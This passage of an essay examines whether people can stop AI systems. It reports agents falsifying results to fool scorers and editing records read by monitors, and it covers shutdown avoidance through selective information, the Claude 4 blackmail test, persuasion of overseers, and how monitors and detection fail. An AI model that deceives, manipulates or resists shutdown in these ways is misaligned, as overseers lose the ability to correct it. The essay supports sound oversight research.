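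The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had given a reason to expect this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Weaker systems that seek power are likely to do it clumsily, where people can catch them and have a chance to learn from it. A more capable system can better judge what it can get away with. If it can tell when people are testing or watching it, it can behave well until misbehaviour is likely to succeed. Warnings could therefore become rarer as the danger grows. Carlsmith also pointed out that people may respond to a warning by patching the particular failure they saw and leaving its cause in place. OpenAI's repairs of 5 July were a small example of this.

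Suppose, with invented numbers, that an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is seeking influence. A clumsy influence-seeking system has a 90% chance of causing a visible incident within a year, and a harmless system has a 5% chance of causing one by accident. If the overseer expects an influence-seeking system to be clumsy, a year without incidents should lower the suspicion from 10% to about 1%. If the overseer expects it to be skilled enough to have only a 10% chance of causing an incident, the same year should lower the suspicion only to about 9.5%.

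Warnings will not necessarily become rarer. Developers will keep using weaker models alongside stronger ones, and the weaker ones may still reveal a fault they share. Researchers can also use tempting situations to draw out bad behaviour before a system is widely used, and a model's written reasoning may reveal a problem even when its actions look innocent. All of these depend on accurate records and on people's ability to understand them, and the 2026 incident raised doubts about both.

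Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified actions or results in at least 96 of the transcripts. Every case they found was a small, obvious test meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reported that none of the such attempts it had seen affected the logs that its own scorers and monitors read. The two accounts may refer to different records. Either way, a monitor is much less useful if agents can edit the records it reads.

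The investigators could not read most of the material themselves, because many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. They used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis over six days on site, and without it they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had itself taken part in the attack. It made errors that took the investigators some time to catch, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its work, but were not confident they would have detected them.

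## AI influence over the people who decide

When people notice a problem with an AI system, someone still has to be willing to stop it, and the system can affect that choice. Overseers often learn what a system is doing partly by asking it. If the wholesaler's manager asks the purchasing agent whether its new suppliers are worth keeping, the agent's advice could affect its own future.

| Form of influence | How it could prevent a stop | What researchers have measured | What remains conjecture |
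|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | The system makes a convincing case for carrying on | AI models change political views and raise donations, and do so better than expert humans | That a model could talk a trained overseer out of a stop |
| Selective information | The system reports what a stop would cost and leaves out what it would prevent | Models with a hidden goal steer people's choices in role-played decisions | That systems in ordinary use do this to stay in operation |
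| Flattery | The overseer comes to trust a system that agrees with them | People trust flattering models more | That flattered overseers order fewer stops |
| Emotional attachment | Users protest against losing the system | Protests helped to bring back a model that OpenAI had withdrawn | That a system could cultivate attachment for this purpose |
| Appeals to moral standing | The system claims that a stop would harm it | People hesitate to switch off robots that protest | That such an appeal would sway a company or a government |

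Threats are another possibility, as the blackmail experiment with Claude 4 showed.

Selective information is hard to catch because every statement may be true. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) defines shutdown avoidance as a model arguing against retiring an AI system by citing the risks of the transition, the money already spent or the loss of institutional memory. Any of these could be a good reason to keep a system. The purchasing agent could truthfully report that the old suppliers now cost 8% more, without mentioning that it had let their discounts lapse. A misled overseer also makes more mistakes, and in the off-switch game those mistakes give the agent a reason to stop deferring to the overseer.

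### The persuasion experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

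The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, shifted opinion by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI-generated content could be as persuasive as human-written content in experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people who were unusually good at persuasion. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human. The best human persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group shifted political attitudes, compared with a chat about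 a neutral topic.

| Persuader | Experience or preparation | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 |
| Selected members of the public | Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
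| The same debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours, including practice against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI models | Instructions to argue with facts | About 13 |

Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. None of the 275 individual persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

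In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months after the political conversations. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. This is reassuring about a single conversation long before an election, but much less reassuring about a decision to stop a system. In the wholesaler example, the harm became permanent within two days, so an argument would only need to work for a weekend. An agent that talks to its overseer every day could also repeat its arguments, and Hackenburg and colleagues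 leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

### What makes a model persuasive

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. In the 2025 experiments, models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points.

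Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in training computation, but later training could matter more. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, then used the reply it chose at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o. A system can therefore be highly persuasive without being among the most capable.

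Speed also helps AI models persuade people. In the 2026 experiments, the models wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. A company could impose the same limits on a system that advises the people overseeing it, though the system might still argue as well as a coached champion debater.

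Models often become less accurate as they become more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, about 81% of the models' claims were accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time when told to use information to argue its case, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the combination of methods that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

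Falsehoods do not seem to make a model more persuasive. Telling one model to use invented facts made it less accurate but no more persuasive. The inaccuracies may be a by-product of trying to say so much. Listeners are poor at spotting them. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt they had been lied to. An overseer would have to check the claims, and checking 37 claims can take much longer than reading them.

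### How far the results apply to overseers

The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, whereas most people will not spend a quarter of an hour arguing with a chatbot about policy. They talked to strangers by text, with at most £1 at stake, and none was deciding whether to stop an AI system. A professional overseer has colleagues, records and a reason to be sceptical, and would have to answer for the result. Knowing more about the issue gives some protection. The AI models' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

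Other differences could make an overseer easier to influence than the people in the experiments. An overseer may have to talk to the system as part of the job, and may know much less about the system's work than the system can report. The system may also have been helping the overseer for months, whereas the models in the experiments were new to the participants.

The participants also heard from only one side. In a real dispute, people who want to stop a system can use AI to find weaknesses in the system's arguments and to make their own case. That could restore some balance, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that if both sides depend on the same few models, the companies that control those models gain leverage. It would be a mistake to ask a second copy of the purchasing agent whether the first should continue.

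### Flattery and attachment: the case of GPT-4o

Flattery can affect a developer's decisions as well as a user's. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering and agreeable, and soon withdrew it. According to OpenAI, some expert testers had warned that the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because users in a trial liked it. In experiments with about 1,600 people that Myra Cheng and colleagues reported later that year, participants trusted flattering models more and were more willing to use them again, so user approval is a poor test for excessive flattery.

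GPT-4o also shows how users' attachment to a model can affect a company's decision to withdraw it. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed it from most users' menus. Protests under the hashtag #Keep4o began within hours. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a student who told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, the company reversed its decision within 24 hours.

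OpenAI (2026) later said it had brought GPT-4o back after feedback from some paying users, who wanted more time to move their work and preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth". It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about six months after the first attempt, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface.

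Attachment to the model was only one reason for the protest. Lai studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days and found that about 27% expressed attachment, 13% described depending on the model for work and 6% did both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they cannot represent users in general. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) analysed 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and found that people also objected to how OpenAI made and announced its decisions. Lai likewise concluded that taking away users' choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest.

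The protest delayed the retirement but did not prevent it, and nobody had called for an emergency stop. But a small minority of users still changed a large company's decision about a model within days. The model did not need to intend this, because its makers had given it a manner that people liked and the users protested to keep it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern. If a model turned out to be dangerous, six more months of use could be serious.

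In October, the campaign went further and proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. OpenAI could never again withdraw the model once its weights were public. The pattern may recur with later models, since *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported similar complaints in November.

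### Does concern for model welfare make systems harder to control?

People may hesitate to stop a system if they think it could suffer. *It was Tragic* (2025) reviews experiments on switching off robots. In 2007, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues found that people were more hesitant to switch off a robot that seemed intelligent and pleasant. In 2018, Aike Horstmann and colleagues found that people were more likely to leave a robot on if it protested. The participants had no pressing reason to switch the robots off, so the results may not apply in an emergency.

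Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) that developers are making this problem worse. He holds that AI systems are not conscious and that consciousness may arise only in living things, though he accepts that the science is unsettled. He mainly criticises Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which treats Claude's moral status as an open question. He argues that a model trained on such a document will act as if it is entitled to freedoms and protections, and that controlling it "may well be impossible". He also calls the reasoning circular, because Anthropic trained Claude to express uncertainty about its own status. EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft would not adopt comparable measures.

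Anthropic writes in Claude's constitution that nobody knows whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests count morally, and that the question is serious enough to justify caution. In the same document, it tells Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight. Anthropic has also argued that treating models considerately can help with safety. In November 2025 it promised to preserve the weights of its released models and interview them before retirement, partly because some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. A retirement that might be reversed should give a model less reason to resist, which fits Tarsney's finding that the argument for resisting is weaker when the agent later gets its options back.

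The evidence so far partly supports both sides. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes work by another team that trained models on text containing claims of consciousness. The models then expressed sadness about shutdown, a dislike of having their reasoning monitored and a wish for autonomy, none of which the training text had mentioned. That supports Suleyman's prediction about what such models will say. But the models remained cooperative on practical tasks, and in the tests by Biyani and colleagues, Anthropic's Fable 5 almost never ignored a stop request that it could verify.

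Neither result settles the matter, because stated preferences could begin to affect behaviour when more is at stake. A better test would be to train two copies of a model on texts that differ only in what they say about moral status, then give both copies the same shutdown tests. That would still leave the ethical question open. If AI systems cannot suffer, welfare measures add some risk and benefit no one except perhaps users, but if some can, refusing to consider their welfare could permit a great deal of harm.

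### Should people hand decisions to AI?

People could also choose to give up the ability to intervene because they expect AI to decide better. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions.

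Supporters of handing control to AI argue that once it can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, more people will die if humans stay in charge. They point to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive less if statistics show the cars are safer. Critics reply that each such step makes the next one easier, until people have lost control of their future. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

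Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the suggestion that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, even at some loss of efficiency or security. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of adopting slogans about human control without changing what they build. Axios stood by its report.

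Mills cites remarks from February that complicate both accounts. Amodei had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but that in many cases they would want to stay in charge even if they decided worse. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his November reply did not address these remarks.

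The three executives' public positions are closer than their language suggests. All three say that people should keep control of society, and all three companies sell systems that do more and more of society's work. They disagree mostly about how much people can delegate before they lose control. The driving comparison works well for decisions that have an agreed measure of success, such as injuries per mile, and where the owner can take back control. It works less well for dividing up an economy's wealth, because people disagree about what a good result would be and might not be able to reverse a bad one.

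Amodei's distinction is useful but may not hold over time. Each order the wholesaler's agent places is a task, but after a year the agent has effectively decided which suppliers survive. A practical test is whether people can still overrule the system and cope with the consequences. That depends on keeping other ways to do the work as well as a formal right of veto.

### Protecting the decision

The best-tested protection is advice from a source other than the system. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made four decisions with an AI assistant: whom to hire, where to invest, which strategy to present to a board and how much file access to give a coding agent. In two of the four, chosen at random, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as gaining access to all the user's personal files. In half of the study's conditions, a second AI model, the warden, read the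 conversation and could warn the person privately but not block anything.

When a warden watched the assistant, people's decisions matched the assistant's hidden goal 30.4% of the time, down from 65.4% without one. The warden was weaker than the assistant, which is encouraging for anyone who has to oversee a more capable system. It helped least with hiring, where the improvement was not statistically significant. It also made people too cautious about honest assistants, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. But when an honest coding agent asked for access to a folder, people usually offered narrower access instead of refusing.

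Some participants might have chosen the hidden goal anyway, so the 65.4% may overstate the assistant's influence. The assistant and the adviser were both Google models, so the adviser was not fully independent. For decisions about stopping a system, it would be safer to use an adviser that comes from another developer and has access to records the system can't edit.

Requiring several people to agree can make it harder to stop a system, even though it seems like a safeguard. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a system can dissuade each of three people from ordering a stop at the rates in this study, and that its success with each person is independent of its success with the others. The table shows the chance that it prevents the stop.

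| Rule for ordering a stop | Without an adviser | With an adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three can order it | 28% | 3% |
| Two must agree | 72% | 22% |
| All three must agree | 96% | 66% |

A single decision-maker would have a 65% chance of ordering a stop with an adviser and a 30% chance without one. Letting any one of three people order a stop raises the chance in both cases. Requiring two to agree raises it only if the system fails to dissuade most people, as happens here when they have an adviser. Requiring all three to agree lowers it in both cases, but that rule suits decisions that give the system more money or access. The real benefit of having three decision-makers would be smaller than in the table, because colleagues influence one another and a good argument may work on all of them. Letting any one of them order a stop will also produce more unnecessary stops.

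Rules can help if people write them before the system has presented its case. The wholesaler could decide in January that the agent must pause if more than a fifth of the firm's trade depends on it, and that only someone who has not discussed the matter with the agent may grant an exception. If the agent gave a persuasive explanation in June, people would have to set aside a rule to act on it, which is harder than making a new judgement in its favour. But people often ignore written rules when they expect things to turn out well, as the pilots who continued unstable landing approaches did.

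Developers can also limit manipulation when they design a system. They can test models for shutdown avoidance before release, keep replies short when a system discusses its own future, and avoid making a product more flattering just because users rate flattery highly. The EU's AI Act already bans purposefully manipulative techniques that materially distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. That ban might not cover a truthful but one-sided report, or a model that is simply very likeable.

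Commercial pressure works against such limits. Wu notes that OpenAI presented lower emotional reliance as an improvement in GPT-5 over GPT-4o. After the protests, OpenAI improved the personality of later models and gave users controls for warmth and enthusiasm. These changes may have helped people leave GPT-4o, but they could also make the next model harder to retire.

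## When people depend on a system too much to stop it

People may leave a dangerous system running even if nobody has misled them, because stopping it would cost more than the harm they expect to prevent. Let *p* be the probability that the system will cause a serious harm, *L* the size of the loss and *C* the cost of stopping. Carrying on has an expected loss of *pL*, so people should stop the system when

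*pL* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/*L*.

Suppose an AI system could cause a $1 billion loss. If shutting it down during a pilot project would cost $1 million, doing so is worthwhile once the probability of that loss passes 0.1%. If the system then spreads through the company until shutting it down would cost $200 million, the probability has to pass 20% before doing so is worthwhile, even though the system is no safer.

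Managers also need much stronger evidence to reach the higher threshold. If they start with a 0.05% estimate of the chance of harm, a warning sign twice as likely to come from a dangerous system as from a harmless one will raise it to 0.1%. To reach 20%, they need a sign about 500 times as likely to come from a dangerous system. Few warnings are that clear, and a skilled system would avoid giving one.

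Wider use of a system often increases the damage it could do as well as the cost of stopping it. If both are ten times higher in ten factories than in one, the threshold for stopping it stays the same. The threshold rises when the cost grows faster than the possible damage, which tends to happen as people give up their alternatives. A company that uses the system in only one of its ten factories can borrow experienced staff from the other nine if it stops the system, but it can't do this once all ten use it.

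Managers who stop an AI system only when the expected loss from running it exceeds the cost of stopping can still end up worse off by waiting. Suppose the system has a 5% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, an expected loss of $50 million. Stopping it during the pilot for $1 million would clearly be worthwhile. If the managers wait for better evidence until stopping costs $200 million, and the chance of harm is still 5%, by the same rule they would keep it running and accept the expected loss of $50 million. When deciding whether to wait, managers should therefore count how much more a later stop would cost.

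The threshold also depends on who bears the losses, because a company bears most of the cost of stopping its own system, but much of the harm may fall on other people. The table shows how probable harm must be for a stop to be worthwhile for the company, assuming a total loss of $1 billion.

| Stage | Cost of stopping | If the company bears the whole loss | If it bears a tenth of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
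| Pilot | $1 million | 0.1% | 1% |
| Several departments | $20 million | 2% | 20% |
| Whole company | $200 million | 20% | Never |

In the last case, even certain harm would cost the company only $100 million, half the cost of stopping.

A system that seeks influence could make itself harder to stop simply by being useful. Each time a wholesaler's AI purchasing agent does a job well and the firm drops its old way of doing that job, the firm comes to depend on the agent more. A system that doesn't seek influence would have the same effect, so the firm can't tell from its dependence whether the agent is seeking influence.

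### Skills that people lose

Staff who work with an AI system may get worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the colon that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, but it was off on some days. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it in the three months afterwards.

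That is a fall of about a fifth, but AI may not have caused all of it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the system arrived, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been overworked (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). They also found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so the growths they missed may have been mostly the less dangerous ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill this way, and listed seasonal variation and a changed mix of patients as possible explanations.

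A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
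|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary. They have little evidence on the less experienced doctors, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

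If the loss of skill is real but temporary, stopping the system will do the most harm in the first days or weeks, which is a problem in an emergency. Neither study covers people who have only worked with AI. Even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. A doctor who trained with AI from the start might have no unaided skill to recover.

People may also be unwilling to go back to working without AI. METR (2026) tried to repeat an experiment in which experienced programmers did some tasks with AI and others without it. More programmers refused to take part than the first time because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One programmer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some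 people off.

The measured benefit was much less clear than the programmers' reluctance. In early 2025, AI had made their tasks take 19% longer. For the ten who returned for the second experiment, AI cut the time by an estimated 18%, but the plausible range was from a 38% saving to a 9% delay. METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger, since the keenest users did not take part. Even so, a manager considering whether to stop a system will mostly hear what staff expect to lose, and such estimates were unreliable in the earlier experiment. A short trial without the system would give the manager a better figure.

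### Old procedures, connected systems and rivals

Skilled people also need the contacts and tools to do the work. Besides losing its old suppliers, the wholesaler may let its contact lists go out of date, and a software upgrade may remove the screen for entering orders by hand. The firm could rebuild all of this, but not quickly.

A system is harder to stop when other systems rely on its output. The purchasing agent's orders might set the delivery schedule, the staff rota and the cash forecast, each in a different program. Stopping the agent would leave those programs running on old information. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how such failures can reinforce one another, as when a communications failure delays the repairs that would restore communications. They also stress that connections alone don't make it inevitable that failures will spread from one system to the next. Much depends on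 whether the backups still work in the conditions that caused the first failure, and a backup that relies on the same AI provider may not.

*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations to plan for a forced shutdown, which could disrupt daily work around the world. Customers may have no say, as when the US government made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

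Competition raises the probability of harm above which a company should stop its system. A company that stops may lose customers to a rival, and the rival's system may then cause the same harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping costs a company $200 million, of which $150 million is business lost to a rival. The rival's system is just as dangerous and takes on half of the work, so stopping prevents only half of a possible $1 billion loss. The company should then stop alone only if the probability of harm is above 40%. If both companies stop together, neither loses customers to the other. Stopping then costs the first company $50 million and the whole loss is prevented, so the threshold drops to 5%.

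Between 5% and 40%, this company would welcome a joint stop but would not act alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, took a similar position in September 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. At the same time, OpenAI published an account of how AI was speeding up its research. Mandatory rules would help in the example because they would bind the rival too.

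### Gradual disempowerment

Competition could also weaken people's influence over society as a whole, even if no AI system sought power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also can't function without human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive, fairly capable and willing to take part. In the United States, pay for work has been around 60% of national output for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI replaces most human work, people lose the income and bargaining power that work gives them.

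Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in one area would then cause losses in the others:

- Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on influencing laws and public opinion, which helps them to replace more.
- A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to represent its citizens than one that lives on taxes from their work.
- AI could give states much more influence over culture and behaviour, which would make it harder for citizens to organise against either the state or the companies.
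- Cultural changes alter how people vote and spend, so they feed back into politics and the economy.

This would make it hard to use one area to repair another. For example, voters might want the state to protect wages, but by then the state might depend on the companies that had cut them.

Aligning each AI system with its owner's wishes might not prevent any of this. Suppose every company had an AI system that obeyed its managers perfectly and stopped whenever they asked. Managers trying to beat their competitors could still use these systems to replace staff and cut back on slow human checks. A company that kept those checks, or switched its system off, would then lose business to the others. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems is not enough, and say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

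The process might not look like an emergency. In the milder version, people grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks, so the usual measures of prosperity don't reflect this loss. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and other necessities. Companies and workers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which would remove the human alternative before the AI system was ready.

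One objection is that new technology has usually made people better off. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest, whereas AI could come to do nearly all thinking work better than people. This reply holds only if AI reaches that level and people don't find new work that others prefer a human to do.

Another objection is that people would notice and act together. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the pressures in each area would undermine attempts to resist in the others. Resistance could fail this way, but the links between areas could also help it. For example, workers who lose their jobs can still vote, and a government they elect could change what companies find profitable.

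People could also keep an income by owning shares in AI companies or receiving payments from the state. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this might keep people wealthy, but think people would still lose their say over the economy. Norway is a somewhat reassuring example, since it has stayed democratic despite large oil revenues. But it was a democracy before it found oil, and its citizens still do most of the country's work.

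Sienicki and Sienicki set a high standard of proof for permanent disempowerment. Handing decisions to AI isn't enough to prove it, because people may keep real decision rights, replacements for the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A long period without recovery doesn't prove that recovery is impossible either. By that standard, *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a coherent way for people to lose control but doesn't show how likely it is.

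### Signs of dependence in 2026

AI companies are among the first places to look for dependence because they use their own systems so heavily. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how far coding agents speed up the company's research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agent computing a day, and that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

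These figures show that agents are replacing some human work, which is the first step in the argument for gradual disempowerment, but not that OpenAI's staff could no longer do the work themselves. Agents still failed at more than half of the shorter tasks, so people had to know how to do those tasks. To measure dependence, OpenAI could switch the agents off for a week and record how much slower its researchers became.

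The results also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Monitoring a training run mostly means watching for technical faults, not misconduct. But if agents do more of a company's monitoring, stopping them all will also make it harder for people to see what is going on.

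Investors have a growing stake in keeping AI systems running. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that bonds issued by the largest cloud companies to pay for AI will more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion, or about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warns that it makes stress in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others.

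The warning about financial stability also bears on the cost of stopping. If a government ordered a major AI company to suspend its main product, the losses could reach pension funds and banks that had never used it. A finance minister would have to include those losses in *C*. The Bank of England also found that recent stress had spread little between markets and that British banks were resilient, so a stop need not cause a crisis. Investors can also favour a stop if they think an accident would cost them more. The same report lists recent incidents with AI agents among the growing risks to the financial system.

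In August 2025, backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also launched Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups that opposes strict AI regulation. It had more than $100 million to spend ahead of the 2026 US elections. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of link between economic and political power. But the industry is divided, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Spending on both sides makes it harder to argue that economic power pushes politics in only one direction.

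### A model of whether people keep control

Developers increasingly depend on AI to help them oversee AI. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, has built a mathematical model of this situation that covers the work AI systems do to build the next generation of AI. Later systems tend to be easier to oversee and correct when this work is cooperative, and harder when it is uncooperative. The main variable, *q*, is the uncooperative share of the work.

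The model also tracks the amount of human work relative to AI work, the problems that developers have found, the ones they have fixed, and the ways in which problems escape notice. It measures time by the growth of AI work instead of in months. In a simplified version that leaves out human work, the uncooperative share of new work is

(1 − *f*) × [*k*(1 − *q*) + *q*].

Here *k* is leakage, the share of cooperative work that accidentally produces uncooperative systems. *f* is the share of uncooperative work that existing fixes catch and turn to good use. This version follows EleutherAI's central assumption that both kinds of work reproduce themselves equally well.

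If *q* is 10% and *k* is 5%, 14.5% of new work would be uncooperative before any fixes. The uncooperative share grows to 11.6% if fixes catch 20% of that work, but shrinks to 8.7% if they catch 40%. In the full model, *f* also changes. People and cooperative AI raise it by finding and fixing problems, while uncooperative AI lowers it by developing ways to avoid detection. Automation also lowers it by creating new kinds of failure that nobody has yet learned to look for. If *f* falls, the uncooperative share rises, which can push *f* down further.

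In the central version, the uncooperative share starts at 5% and settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, though it calls that threshold somewhat arbitrary. It ran the model many times with different plausible values, and 35% of those runs ended well. The table shows how single changes affect the central version.

| Change | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| Half as much leakage from cooperative AI | Below 10% |
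| Uncooperative work less than 70% as good at reproducing itself | Below 10% |
| Three times as much monitoring | Below 10% |
| Known problems fixed six times as fast | Below 10%, though even much faster fixing leaves about 8% |
| Known problems fixed more slowly | Uncooperative work takes over |
| A better starting point or better human work alone | Still above 10% |

The model also gives a rough measure of dependence. AI work is measured by its contribution to progress, so when AI and people contribute equally, removing the AI would halve the rate of progress. When AI contributes ten times as much as people, removing it would cut the rate by about 91%. In the central version, the uncooperative share crosses the 10% line at about that point, roughly 1.4 years after AI and people contribute equally. Developers would therefore have the most reason to stop the AI at about the time when stopping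 it would eliminate most of their progress.

These results depend heavily on uncertain assumptions. EleutherAI assumes that all misbehaviour reproduces itself in later systems, which it acknowledges isn't true today. If only a tenth did, the uncooperative share would end at about 1.5%. The model also assumes that leakage stays constant and that fixes are never applied to cooperative work by mistake, so it leaves out the harm from false alarms. Because it assumes that nobody changes policy when misbehaviour rises, it is best read as a projection of what could happen if people don't intervene. It can't show whether they would still be willing to.

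Visible misbehaviour gives some warning of a bad outcome. Of the runs where the observed rate was no higher than today's at the point when AI and people contributed equally, 60% ended well, compared with 29% of the runs where it was higher. But for every good run there was a bad one whose observed rate stayed within two percentage points of the good run's throughout, so a clean record could not establish that a developer was safe.

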